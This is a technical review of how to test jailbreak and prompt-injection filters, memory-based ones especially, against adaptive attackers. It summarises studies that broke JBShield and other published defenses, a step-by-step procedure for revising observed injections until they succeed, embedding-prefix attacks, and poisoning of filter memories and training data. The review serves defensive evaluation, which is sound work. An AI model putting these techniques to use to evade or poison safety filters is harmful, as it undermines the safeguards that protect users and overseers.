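JBShield, a jailbreak detector, works rather like a memory-based filter. It stores two directions computed from example prompts and compares the protected model's activations with them. The toxic direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The other, computed from about 30 known examples, separates one family of jailbreaks from plain harmful requests. JBShield flags a prompt only if its similarity to both directions reaches a threshold.

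The JBShield paper reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% on Llama-3-8B, even against versions of GCG aimed at both scores. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) attacked the defense again with full access to the model and the detector. It used GCG with several new objectives and up to 600 steps for each of 100 HarmBench requests.

| What the attack tried to suppress | Requests with a candidate prompt | Reported ASR | Goals achieved out of 100 |
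|---|---|---|---|
| The model's refusal | 98 | 6.1% | 6 |
| The jailbreak score | 100 | 0.0% | 0 |
| The toxic score | 94 | 50.0% | 47 |
| The refusal and the toxic score | 88 | 53.4% | 47 |

Derya and Sunar calculate their rates over only the requests for which the search produced a candidate, so the last column converts those rates into numbers of goals. The attack had to lower only one of the two scores, because JBShield flags a prompt only when both are high enough.

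Ignoring the detector ruined the attack. Ignoring the model also ruined it when the target was the jailbreak score, but didn't change the number of goals achieved when the target was the toxic score. Perhaps the model's refusals depend on the same signs of harm as the toxic score, so a prompt that lowers the score also makes refusal less likely. An evaluator can't know beforehand whether evading a detector will help or hurt the jailbreak, which is a good reason to include both the detector and the model in the objective.

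Giving JBShield more example prompts didn't fix it. Derya and Sunar recomputed its directions from between 10 and 50 prompts of each type and repeated the combined attack, which achieved between 38 and 59 goals, with no steady decline as the number of prompts grew. JBShield also has a mode that pushes the model's activations back towards refusal, but the combined attack still achieved 27 goals with that mode on.

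They then built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), that stores no jailbreaks at all. It records what ordinary prompts look like inside the model and flags whatever looks different. For each prompt it computes 15 numbers: the cosine similarity between the model's activations and a "refusal direction", at three layers and for each of the last five tokens. It measures how far these are from a typical set using the Mahalanobis distance:

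d(x) = √((f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ))

Here f(x) is the list of 15 numbers, μ is the average list for a set of ordinary prompts, and Σ records how the numbers vary together. Deviations count for more in directions where ordinary prompts hardly vary. RTV computes a prompt's distance from harmless prompts and from plain harmful ones, which the model would normally refuse, and flags the prompt if it is far from both groups.

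With the threshold set to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts, RTV caught all 164 prompts from the attack that had beaten JBShield. Derya and Sunar then attacked RTV with full knowledge of it. Their best attempt achieved 7 of 100 goals and used 13 times as many steps on average. They think this is because making the model comply conflicts with keeping its activations normal.

The test is better than most designers give their own defenses, but the attack may have been weak. The printed objective contains the term λ/(d² + ε), where d is the distance from the harmless group and ε is a tiny constant. GCG minimizes the objective, and this term shrinks as d grows, so it would push prompts away from the harmless group when the aim was to move them closer. That may be only a misprint, and the code was not yet public. But of the five values of λ that Derya and Sunar tried, the smallest worked best,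 as you would expect if the term was hindering the attack, though a real conflict between the two aims could have the same effect.

RTV also missed 42% of PAIR prompts and 28% of AutoDAN prompts, even though nobody had tuned either set to evade it. An attacker who can choose a method would probably start with one of these two.

### Optimizing embedding similarity

JBShield's attackers had the model's weights. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* shows that an attacker can also control the similarity of embeddings with nothing but paid access to the encoder. Its attacker wants a planted document to be found, which is the reverse of evasion. Write q for the search query and D for the malicious text. The attacker looks for a short prefix x that maximises

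cos(E(q), E(x followed by D))

where E is the encoder. The method begins by drawing 5,000 random prefixes of ten tokens. It keeps the fifth that score highest, makes their tokens more likely in the next draw and repeats this 30 times. That takes 150,000 calls to the encoder, which cost about $0.21 with OpenAI's small embedding model. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* reports nearly perfect retrieval on most of its 11 data sets, and large commercial encoders were no safer than small open ones. A prefix tuned for one malicious text also worked on others, raising their similarity to the query from about −0.1 to as much as 0.76.

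Ten tokens can therefore move an embedding a long way. Someone evading a filter would use the same method to lower the prompt's highest similarity to any stored attack. That is easier in one respect, because the prompt can end up anywhere outside the blocked regions, but harder in others, because it has to avoid every stored attack at once, the attacker may not know what is stored, and the added tokens must not spoil the jailbreak. The study didn't test evasion, so it shows that embedding similarity can be manipulated but not how often a jailbreaker would succeed.

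The attack depends on knowing the encoder. Prefixes tuned on a small Qwen encoder worked only 10% of the time on OpenAI's, although prefixes tuned on OpenAI's worked 74% of the time on average across the encoders tested. An evaluator who uses a substitute encoder could easily mistake poor transfer for a strong filter.

### Twelve defenses against adaptive attackers

Nasr and colleagues ran their four kinds of attack against 12 published defenses in October 2025. For each defense, they chose an attack they expected to work and used the benchmarks the defense's designers had used, with some additions.

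Three of the defenses change the text around the user's request. Spotlighting marks trusted text with special symbols, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted material. Standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, but evolutionary search succeeded more than 95% of the time. RPO adds a protective instruction tuned on earlier attacks, and attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded against it 98% of the time.

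Two other defenses rely on a secret. Data Sentinel gives a model a hidden key to repeat and treats failure to repeat it as a sign of prompt injection. The attackers got past it every time and made the protected model do their task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defense. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different task and looks for actions that occur in both runs. Search attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about MELON and 95% when the attacker had its paper and code.

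Three other defenses come closest to memory because their designers trained a model on collected or generated attacks, though what the model learns stays in its weights instead of in a store. Reinforcement learning broke Circuit Breakers, a jailbreak defense, in 100% of cases. StruQ, a prompt injection defense, failed in every case tested. Standard attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign, also a prompt injection defense, 2% of the time, and search succeeded 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't protect a model against new ones. They note that adversarial training of image classifiers gave real protection only when designers kept generating new attacks against the classifier as it learned.

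That conclusion is a warning for memory-based filters, which also start from a fixed set of examples, but it doesn't transfer directly. None of the 12 is known to retrieve stored attacks. A trained model may fail to generalise for reasons unrelated to nearest neighbours, and a store of past attacks is quicker to update than a trained model.

The remaining four are filters that screen text for prompt injections. For these, the search received the filter's confidence score as well as its verdict. The table shows the ASR for three of the models tested and the share of ordinary user tasks that the Gemini agent completed.

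| Filter | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B | User tasks completed (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 75% | 100% | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 94% | 75% | 99% | 72% |
| Protect AI | 90% | 81% | 94% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 90% | 56% | 82% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 49% | 61% | 39% |

Nasr and colleagues summarise the Gemini column as attack success rates of over 90% against three filters and 71% against PIGuard. PIGuard resisted attacks best, but with it in place the agent completed barely half as many ordinary tasks. Protect AI's figures exclude attacks that the filter accidentally made impossible, which may explain why one of its figures is higher than the figure with no filter.

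The search tried encodings, other languages, file formats and fake system messages. The researchers looked only briefly, but they noticed no strategy in the successful attacks that wasn't already in the literature or online. This supports the defenders' reply that attackers recombine a limited set of tricks. A filter that stored known strategies might have recognised many of these attacks, but nobody tested one.

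### People against programs

The same team ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes, and more than 500 people entered. They attacked AI agents with prompt injections, watched what the agent did after each attempt and tried again. Nobody told them whether a defense was active. Shorter successful attacks earned more points, which encouraged people to keep experimenting. The entrants beat all 40 challenges.

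Human attackers and the search both attacked the same 29 combinations of task, model and defense. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours people because it counts a whole crowd as one attacker. Up to several hundred people worked on each combination, while the search had a single run of at most 800 queries, and its results varied a lot between runs. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

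Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the search's candidates, and current models may well do better. A few human testers can't replace 500, so evaluators should report the number of testers, their experience and the time they spent, along with their success rate.

### A test that starts from observed attacks

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, provide a design that an evaluator of a memory-based filter could adopt almost unchanged. They collected prompt injections that a deployed browser agent had met on real websites. Their attack framework, BrowseSafe-Adapt, takes one of these as a starting point and revises it until it works:

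1. Fix the user's task, the attacker's goal and an automatic check for whether the agent has met that goal.
2. Try the original injection unchanged.
3. If it fails, have one model explain why from the agent's actions, and another revise the wording, format or position. Neither may change the task or the goal.
4. File every attempt by strategy and by which part of the goal it missed. Choose the next group to work on by its progress so far, with a bonus for groups that have had few tries.
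5. Reset the system and try again, up to 64 attempts in all. Now and then, return to the original injection so that the search doesn't get stuck.

On 1,024 tasks, the original injections succeeded between 0.5% and 4.0% of the time, depending on the agent. After revision, the attack success rate was 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and 79% to 95% against five other agents.

Chen and colleagues then put a filter in front of one agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The filter was a small classifier they had trained on pages with and without observed injections. It blocked 94.5% of the pages carrying the original injections, which would look like a success in a static test.

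| Attempts allowed | ASR without the filter | ASR with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the original) | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| 64 | 93.6% | 84.2% |

The filter also blocked 6.9% of clean pages. Of the 862 successful attacks against the filtered agent, 848 used a page that the filter had passed. The other 14 succeeded even though the filter blocked the page, for instance when the attacker's goal was to disrupt the task.

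Since this filter is a trained classifier, the numbers don't predict how well a filter that stores past attacks would perform. An evaluator could adapt the design by taking the starting attacks from the filter's own store. The filter is certain to block those attacks if they are unchanged, so any success would come from the revisions. The reset in the last step should also cover the store, or later attempts will face a different filter from the first.

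### Whether such budgets are realistic

Nasr and colleagues test whether a defense works at all, not how much effort it takes to break. Their attacker therefore has a cluster of processors, 800 free tries per goal and a live view of the filter's confidence score, though an operator might object that no real attacker has all of these. Security researchers conventionally assume a well-equipped attacker, so that a good result reflects the defense and not the attacker's limits. A defense may still rely on the computation needed to break it, as encryption does. But breaking good encryption would take more computation than any existing technology can supply, while anyone can rent processors for a few days.

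This answers the objection if the claim is that a filter is secure, but some operators only want to make attacks harder, and Nasr and colleagues agree that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. Those operators need to know how many attempts an attack takes, and the measured numbers are low. When search beat a filter protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries to the first success was 21 for PromptGuard, 22 for Model Armor, 30 for Protect AI and 46 for PIGuard. These medians leave out the cases where search failed. In the BrowseSafe-Adapt test, eight attempts were enough for 60% of the goals.

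The objection is stronger when it concerns feedback. Anyone can download PromptGuard and read its scores, but an attacker can't do that with a private store of past attacks. An outsider who plants an injection on a web page usually can't watch the victim's agent the way BrowseSafe-Adapt does, and would have to practice on a copy. An evaluator can address this by running the search twice, once with scores and once with only the feedback a real attacker would get.

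### Telling a strong defense from a weak attack

If a search fails against a filter, either the filter is good or the search is bad. The usual control is a run with the filter off, which also shows how much the filter contributes. In the table of four filters, GPT-5 Mini had an ASR of 75% both with PromptGuard and with no filter, so PromptGuard contributed nothing there, even though 75% looks better than Gemini's 94%.

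The evaluator can then weaken the filter gradually, for example by raising the threshold from 0.80 towards 1. The ASR should climb towards its value with the filter off. If it stays low, something is wrong with the search or the set-up. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) varies the attacker's strength instead. Its attacker changes a model's input embeddings directly, without writing any text, and the researchers control how many numbers in each embedding it may alter. With no limit, the attack nearly always succeeded against every defense they tried, so they could be confident that the attack worked. This method suits defenses inside the model, but not a separate filter that reads text.

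Another useful control is a defense that others have already broken, which is how Blacklight exposed the weak attacks in Lee and colleagues' tests.

A plateau in successful attacks is reassuring only if several independent runs show it. Nasr and colleagues' search usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries, yet they expected more runs per goal to raise the attack success rate considerably. Progress can also come suddenly, so a tester who stops early may overestimate a defense. Against Data Sentinel, the reinforcement-learning attacker scored badly for a long time, then found a few prompts that partly worked and quickly refined them into a reliable attack.

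An attack that a paper calls "adaptive" may not have adapted to the filter. *SelfGrader* (2026), which presents a jailbreak detector, classes two attack methods as adaptive because they use feedback from the target model, but an attack can use that feedback without ever receiving a verdict from the detector. To tell whether an attack adapted to the filter, the reader has to check which system's replies the attacker saw and what the attack's objective rewarded.

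Reading the attacker's output also helps catch mistakes in the evaluation. In the StruQ test, the attacker raised its score by repeating a word many times, because language models tend to echo repeated text. This exploited the scoring and revealed nothing about the defense. A bug that stops the attack from working properly is easier to miss, because it produces the result the designer hoped for. *yet another broken defense* (Carlini, 2024) describes an image defense that was accepted at a leading security conference even though its own figures showed that the evaluation had gone wrong. Changing one line of the evaluation code reduced the classifier's accuracy under attack to 0%. The designers added a new component to prevent this, and Carlini broke that version by changing one more line.

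## Testing a filter that keeps learning

The tests described so far use a fixed store of past attacks, but an operator can add new attacks as they appear. The best argument for memory-based filters is that they need not stop the first attack if they stop the next ones. This works only if the filter recognises new versions of an attack after seeing one or two examples, and the operator adds those examples before attackers do much damage.

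### Learning from one example

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark for this kind of defense. The defense sees a few successful examples of each of six attack strategies, including PAIR, ReNeLLM and ciphers. It is then tested on new attacks. Some use the same strategies on different harmful requests, and others use a variant that the defense hasn't seen. For instance, if the examples used a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, the variant uses Morse code.

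One example is very little to learn from, so a language model first writes up to 1,000 imitations of the attacks seen for each strategy, aimed at other harmful requests. Peng and colleagues compared five ways of using them:

- *Regex:* a language model writes regular expressions that match the attacks.
- *Guard fine-tuning:* the operator retrains a language model that classifies prompts.
- *Embedding:* the operator trains a small classifier on the attacks' embeddings.
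- *Guard few-shot:* the filter retrieves the five stored attacks most similar to each prompt and shows them to a language model, which judges the prompt.
- *Defense prompt:* a language model writes a text that neutralises the attack when added to the user's prompt.

Guard few-shot is the only one of the five that looks up stored attacks by similarity. Guard fine-tuning, a trained classifier, performed best. After one example of each strategy, it cut the attack success rate (ASR) by a factor of more than 240 on the same strategies and more than 15 on the unseen variants, averaged over three models. Its ASR over both kinds of attack was about 12% without the imitations and about 1.3% with all of them.

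Regex also achieved a more than 15-fold reduction on the strategies it had seen, using one example of each. But regex and embedding weakened most on the variants, while guard few-shot weakened less. A memory-based filter may therefore generalise better if a language model reads the retrieved attacks than if the filter relies on patterns or embeddings alone.

All five methods refused somewhat more harmless prompts after learning, though Peng and colleagues consider the increase acceptable. They drew the harmless prompts for both training and testing from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, so the increase could be larger on other traffic.

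The variants stand in for attackers who adapt, but the researchers chose them in advance, and nobody searched for attacks that the updated defense still missed. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know the method may design attacks to exploit it. They could generate imitations in the same way, train a copy of the updated classifier and search for prompts that the copy lets through.

### What a developer has measured

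Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes using this approach in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). Its filters are classifiers trained to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from earlier tests by human attackers and split them by date. It trained a classifier on imitations of attacks from the earlier half, and the attack success rate on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%.

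Splitting by date is more realistic than splitting at random, because the classifier has to handle attacks that people wrote later. But those people were attacking an older system and never saw the new classifier, so the test doesn't measure how they would have responded to it.

Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, and evaluating it took another one to two hours. Deployment could add days, and Anthropic says the whole response commonly takes one to ten days. The new classifier also blocked more harmless material. On a set of difficult biology questions, false positives rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

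A more recent case involved Claude Fable 5, a model with classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity work. The US government placed export controls on it in June 2026 and lifted them 19 days later, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Before redeploying the model, Anthropic trained an improved classifier to block a reported bypass. The 19 days don't measure how fast Anthropic can patch, since the release also depended on the government.

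Reducing false refusals can take longer than blocking an attack. Fable 5 launched with a very broad biology classifier, and Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it to let more harmless requests through. A filter that also stores harmless prompts, like Galinkin and Sablotny's vector database, could be faster to fix because one new record can correct a false refusal.

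### Memories that learn from live traffic

Choi and colleagues also ran their tests of withheld attack methods with MEMBRANE learning during use. Each withheld attack arrived as a stream of prompts mixed with harmless counterparts. MEMBRANE judged each prompt before it could learn from that prompt, and no request appeared twice. A language model from a different family reviewed each decision and supplied the feedback, without seeing the correct labels.

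Six attacks and two benchmarks made 12 streams. MEMBRANE's overall score, which combines attacks refused and harmless prompts allowed, improved clearly on 11 of them. For five of the streams, the table compares the memory without learning to the memory at the end of the stream.

| Benchmark and withheld attack | ASR without learning | ASR after learning | False refusals without learning | False refusals after learning |
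|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, PAP | 46.6% | 27.0% | 2.5% | 5.4% |
| HarmBench, PAIR | 17.2% | 16.4% | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| HarmBench, FlipAttack | 15.0% | 0.7% | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| AgentHarm, PAP | 73.9% | 34.5% | 5.1% | 17.0% |
| AgentHarm, AutoDAN-Turbo | 53.4% | 39.9% | 4.5% | 9.4% |

MEMBRANE almost eliminated FlipAttack, which reverses text in a recognisable way, but persuasion attacks (PAP) still succeeded on more than a quarter of HarmBench requests after hundreds of prompts. False refusals rose on 11 of the 12 streams and more than tripled for persuasion attacks on agents.

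These figures cover only the end of each stream, so they leave out the harmful answers that MEMBRANE let through while it was learning. The test was also easier than live traffic because every attack in a stream used the same method and came with a matching harmless prompt, which a real operator would have to write or find.

Leng and colleagues tested MAAG, which stores a model's hidden states, after one, five and ten rounds of attack and defense. Detection improved over the rounds and then levelled off, but it stayed flat when they switched off memory updates. They don't describe an attacker who revised the prompts between rounds.

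MAAG could also reinforce its own errors, because it stores prompts as attacks or as harmless according to its final classification. If it misclassifies a new jailbreak as harmless and keeps the record, similar jailbreaks become more likely to pass. MAAG does not use new records until it has selected the novel attacks and high-quality examples, but that selection can help only if it catches the misclassification.

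*A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu and Hooi, 2026) tests a defense that starts with an empty memory and writes a rule whenever an attack succeeds. The rule describes the attack's disguise, such as nested role-play, instead of the harmful topic. Hu and Hooi sent attacks in batches of 20, with a separate stream for each of four attack families. On Gemini 3 Flash, the attack success rate fell to nearly zero after the first batch in every stream.

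Their overall rates include the early successes, which the MEMBRANE figures leave out. But some of the rates look too low. The reported ASR is 0.1% for three of the four families on Gemini, but a single success among the test set's 520 requests would be 0.19%. A reader would need the raw counts to resolve this.

False refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, rose from 3.6% to 9.6% after the system had learned all four families. Hu and Hooi attribute the increase to the classifier that labels prompts, which mislabels phrases such as "kill a process" as attacks, and they conclude that a fuller memory doesn't cause more false refusals. But those errors cause refusals only once the memory contains rules for them to trigger, so the growth of the memory does contribute to the increase.

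The same classifier creates a weakness that attackers can exploit. If it labels a prompt harmless, the system neither applies a rule nor writes one, even when its own judge finds the answer harmful. An attacker who gets past the classifier could therefore keep using the same jailbreak without the system ever writing a rule against it. Hu and Hooi say their system withstood an adaptive attack that combined several disguises, but give no figures for it.

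### Adding an attacker who changes after each update

In the streams and rounds with published figures, the defense changes but the attacker doesn't respond to the changes. Such tests measure how quickly a filter learns an attack, which is useful to know if most attackers copy jailbreaks from each other. To find out what happens when the attacker also learns, an evaluator can have the two sides take turns:

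1. *Save the starting store.* Set aside two groups of harmful requests, one for developing attacks and one for measuring how widely a successful attack works. Set aside harmless prompts too.
2. *Let the attacker search.* Allow a fixed number of prompts, with the feedback a real attacker would get. If the filter learns from blocked prompts in normal use, let it do so here.
3. *Let the attacker use what works.* Apply the successful method to the second group of requests at a realistic rate, and count the harmful answers until the filter stops it.
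4. *Update the filter.* Give the operator only the attacks that its monitoring actually catches, and make the update wait as long as it would in practice. The evaluator shouldn't hand over successes that monitoring missed.
5. *Check the update.* Replay the old attacks, then run the harmless prompts, including new ones that resemble the records just added.
6. *Return to the attacker.* The attacker keeps everything learned so far and begins from the last successful method. Continue for at least ten rounds, then restore the starting store and repeat the whole sequence several times.

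Two comparisons make the results easier to interpret. The first tests the filter against an attacker who never changes, to show whether the filter has learned the old attacks. The second tests the adaptive attacker against a filter that never updates, to show how much the attacker improves through practice alone.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the unchanging attacker's ASR falls from 40% to 1% after the first update. The changing attacker needs 300 tries to find a working method in the first round, 320 in the fifth and 310 in the tenth. The filter has learned every attack it saw, but the next one is no harder to find. If the changing attacker instead needed 300, 3,000 and 30,000 tries, each update would be blocking other attacks too, and the defenders' argument would be much stronger.

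The evaluator should report false refusals for every round as well, since small increases add up over many updates.

### Harm per cycle

The number of tries doesn't by itself determine how much harm a learning filter allows. Let T be the number of tries needed to find a new working jailbreak, and r the number of tries per hour. Once attackers have the jailbreak, they obtain u harmful answers per hour between them, until a patch stops it P hours later. Then

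harmful answers per cycle = u × P

length of a cycle in hours = T/r + P

P includes the time to notice the attack, add it to the filter, check the change and deploy it. The next table assumes 10 tries and 20 uses per hour. All the numbers are invented.

| Tries needed | Hours to patch | Harmful answers per cycle | Length of cycle | Harmful answers per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2 | 40 | 32 hours | 30 |
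| 300 | 6 | 120 | 36 hours | 80 |
| 300 | 120 | 2,400 | 150 hours | 384 |
| 30 | 6 | 120 | 9 hours | 320 |
| 3,000 | 6 | 120 | 306 hours | 9 |

Without any patch, the attackers would get 480 harmful answers a day. A six-hour patch reduces this to 80 if each new jailbreak takes 300 tries, but only to 320 if it takes 30. Patching quickly therefore helps much more when the filter is already hard to beat.

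The calculation assumes that attackers start searching for the next jailbreak only after a patch, but they can also search while the current one still works, or keep several in reserve. An attacker with enough in reserve would never have to wait, and the daily total would return to 480. If monitoring never detects an attack, the operator won't know to patch it, so a test that assumes perfect detection will underestimate the harm.

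Anthropic makes a similar estimate for its own safeguards. It expects that highly effective, publicly known jailbreaks that work across a whole weapons domain will be available for at most one day in every five to ten. In a public challenge on earlier classifiers, four people got answers to all eight test questions, after an average of about 50 hours' work. If one such person worked eight hours a day and published each jailbreak, and each patch took a day, a jailbreak would be available about one day in seven, which fits the estimate. If each patch took ten days, one would be available more than 60% of the time.

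Anthropic argues that interruptions matter because an amateur trying to build such a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that lasts a day would not provide enough help. The company acknowledges that its safeguards protect less well against threats that require only a little help from the model.

If attackers use a jailbreak u times an hour, an operator who can tolerate at most A harmful answers per cycle has to patch it within A/u hours. When A is 10 and u is 20, the limit is half an hour, which is barely enough for Anthropic to retrain a classifier. Adding a record to a memory takes much less time, but someone still has to notice the attack and check that the new record doesn't block harmless prompts.

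When a single answer can cause unacceptable harm, A is less than 1 and no patch is fast enough. Under Anthropic's 2026 draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks, one output can justify a higher rating on its own, for example if it reveals an unknown critical flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak with no near-term fix can also justify a higher rating. For such harms, the evaluator should judge the filter by its ASR before it has learned anything about the attack.

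### Poisoning the memory

An attacker can also try to plant false records in a filter that learns, an attack called poisoning. The attacker may want the filter to pass harmful prompts, or to block harmless ones until users complain and the operator loosens it or switches it off.

Choi and colleagues tested both aims on MEMBRANE. One attacker could influence only the feedback the memory learned from. The other could write crafted records directly into the store, which would require access an ordinary user shouldn't have. False records made up 10% or 20% of the total.

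| Attacker, with 20% false records | False refusals when the aim is to block harmless prompts | ASR when the aim is to pass harmful ones |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean memory) | 10.8% | 2.1% |
| Influences feedback only | 15.4% | 2.5% |
| Writes to the store | 32.1% | 2.1% |
| Writes to the store, but new records get a tenth of the weight | 10.8% | 2.1% |

Poisoning tripled false refusals but hardly changed the attack success rate, which stayed at or below 2.5% in every test. Choi and colleagues think this is because the retrieved records inform the language model's decision but don't determine it. A filter that copies the nearest record's label could do much worse, since storing a single harmful prompt as harmless would let that prompt through.

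The fix was to lower the weight of unvetted records to 0.1. MEMBRANE ranks records by similarity times weight, so an unvetted record that matches the prompt perfectly now scores only 0.1. By comparison, a record whose embedding is at a right angle to the prompt's has a similarity of 0.5 before weighting. Once the store has enough vetted records to fill the 15 places, unvetted ones almost never reach the model.

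That stops the false records, but it also stops the filter from learning from genuine attacks until someone vets them. The vetting time then counts toward the patch time. Choi and colleagues report the live streams and the reduced weight as separate experiments, so they don't show how much of the improvement on new attacks would remain with the reduced weight. An evaluator should test the two together.

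Poisoning can do more damage when the update retrains a classifier. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) attacked the step in Peng and colleagues' method where a language model writes imitations of reported jailbreaks. The attacker submits jailbreaks containing a prompt injection that makes the model write misleading training examples. Eighteen submissions were enough to poison about 1% of the training data.

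One version of the attack made the updated classifier block harmless prompts on a chosen subject. The classifier flagged 98% of questions about professional law and an average of 77.8% across five targeted subjects, but only 4.7% on other subjects. Another version made the classifier let through up to 96% of harmful requests if they contained a feature the attacker had chosen.

Such an attack can be easy to miss in an average false refusal rate. If questions about law make up 1% of traffic and the filter blocks 98% of them, the overall rate rises by less than one percentage point. After each update, evaluators should compare the false refusal rate for each subject and format with the rate before the update.

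Huang and colleagues tried two defenses. In the first, a language model screened the submissions, but it missed 10.3% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. In the second, they used MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, to write the imitations, which reduced false positives on law from 98% to 0%. But the poisoned submissions used fixed templates, and Nasr and colleagues had broken MetaSecAlign in other tests with their search, so an adaptive attacker might get past this defense too.

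These results concern a trained classifier, but some memory-based filters have a similar weak point. In Hu and Hooi's system, MEMBRANE and SafetyMem, a language model reads attacks and writes what goes into the memory. An attack could contain instructions for that model as well as for the protected model.

User feedback is another way to decide what to store. In *AgentAntibody* (2026), a memory for defending AI agents against prompt injection, users can mark an agent's action as a successful attack or a false alarm. The system creates a new record if an attack succeeded and no record had matched, but if an existing record caused the mistake, it revises that record. It treats its own blocks as weak evidence, which limits how much it learns from its errors.

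User feedback is more trustworthy for prompt injections, where the user is normally the victim, than for jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker. A jailbreaker could report every block as a false alarm and ask the filter to allow the prompt. The turn-by-turn test should therefore let the attacker use some tries for false reports and planted records whenever the real system accepts them.
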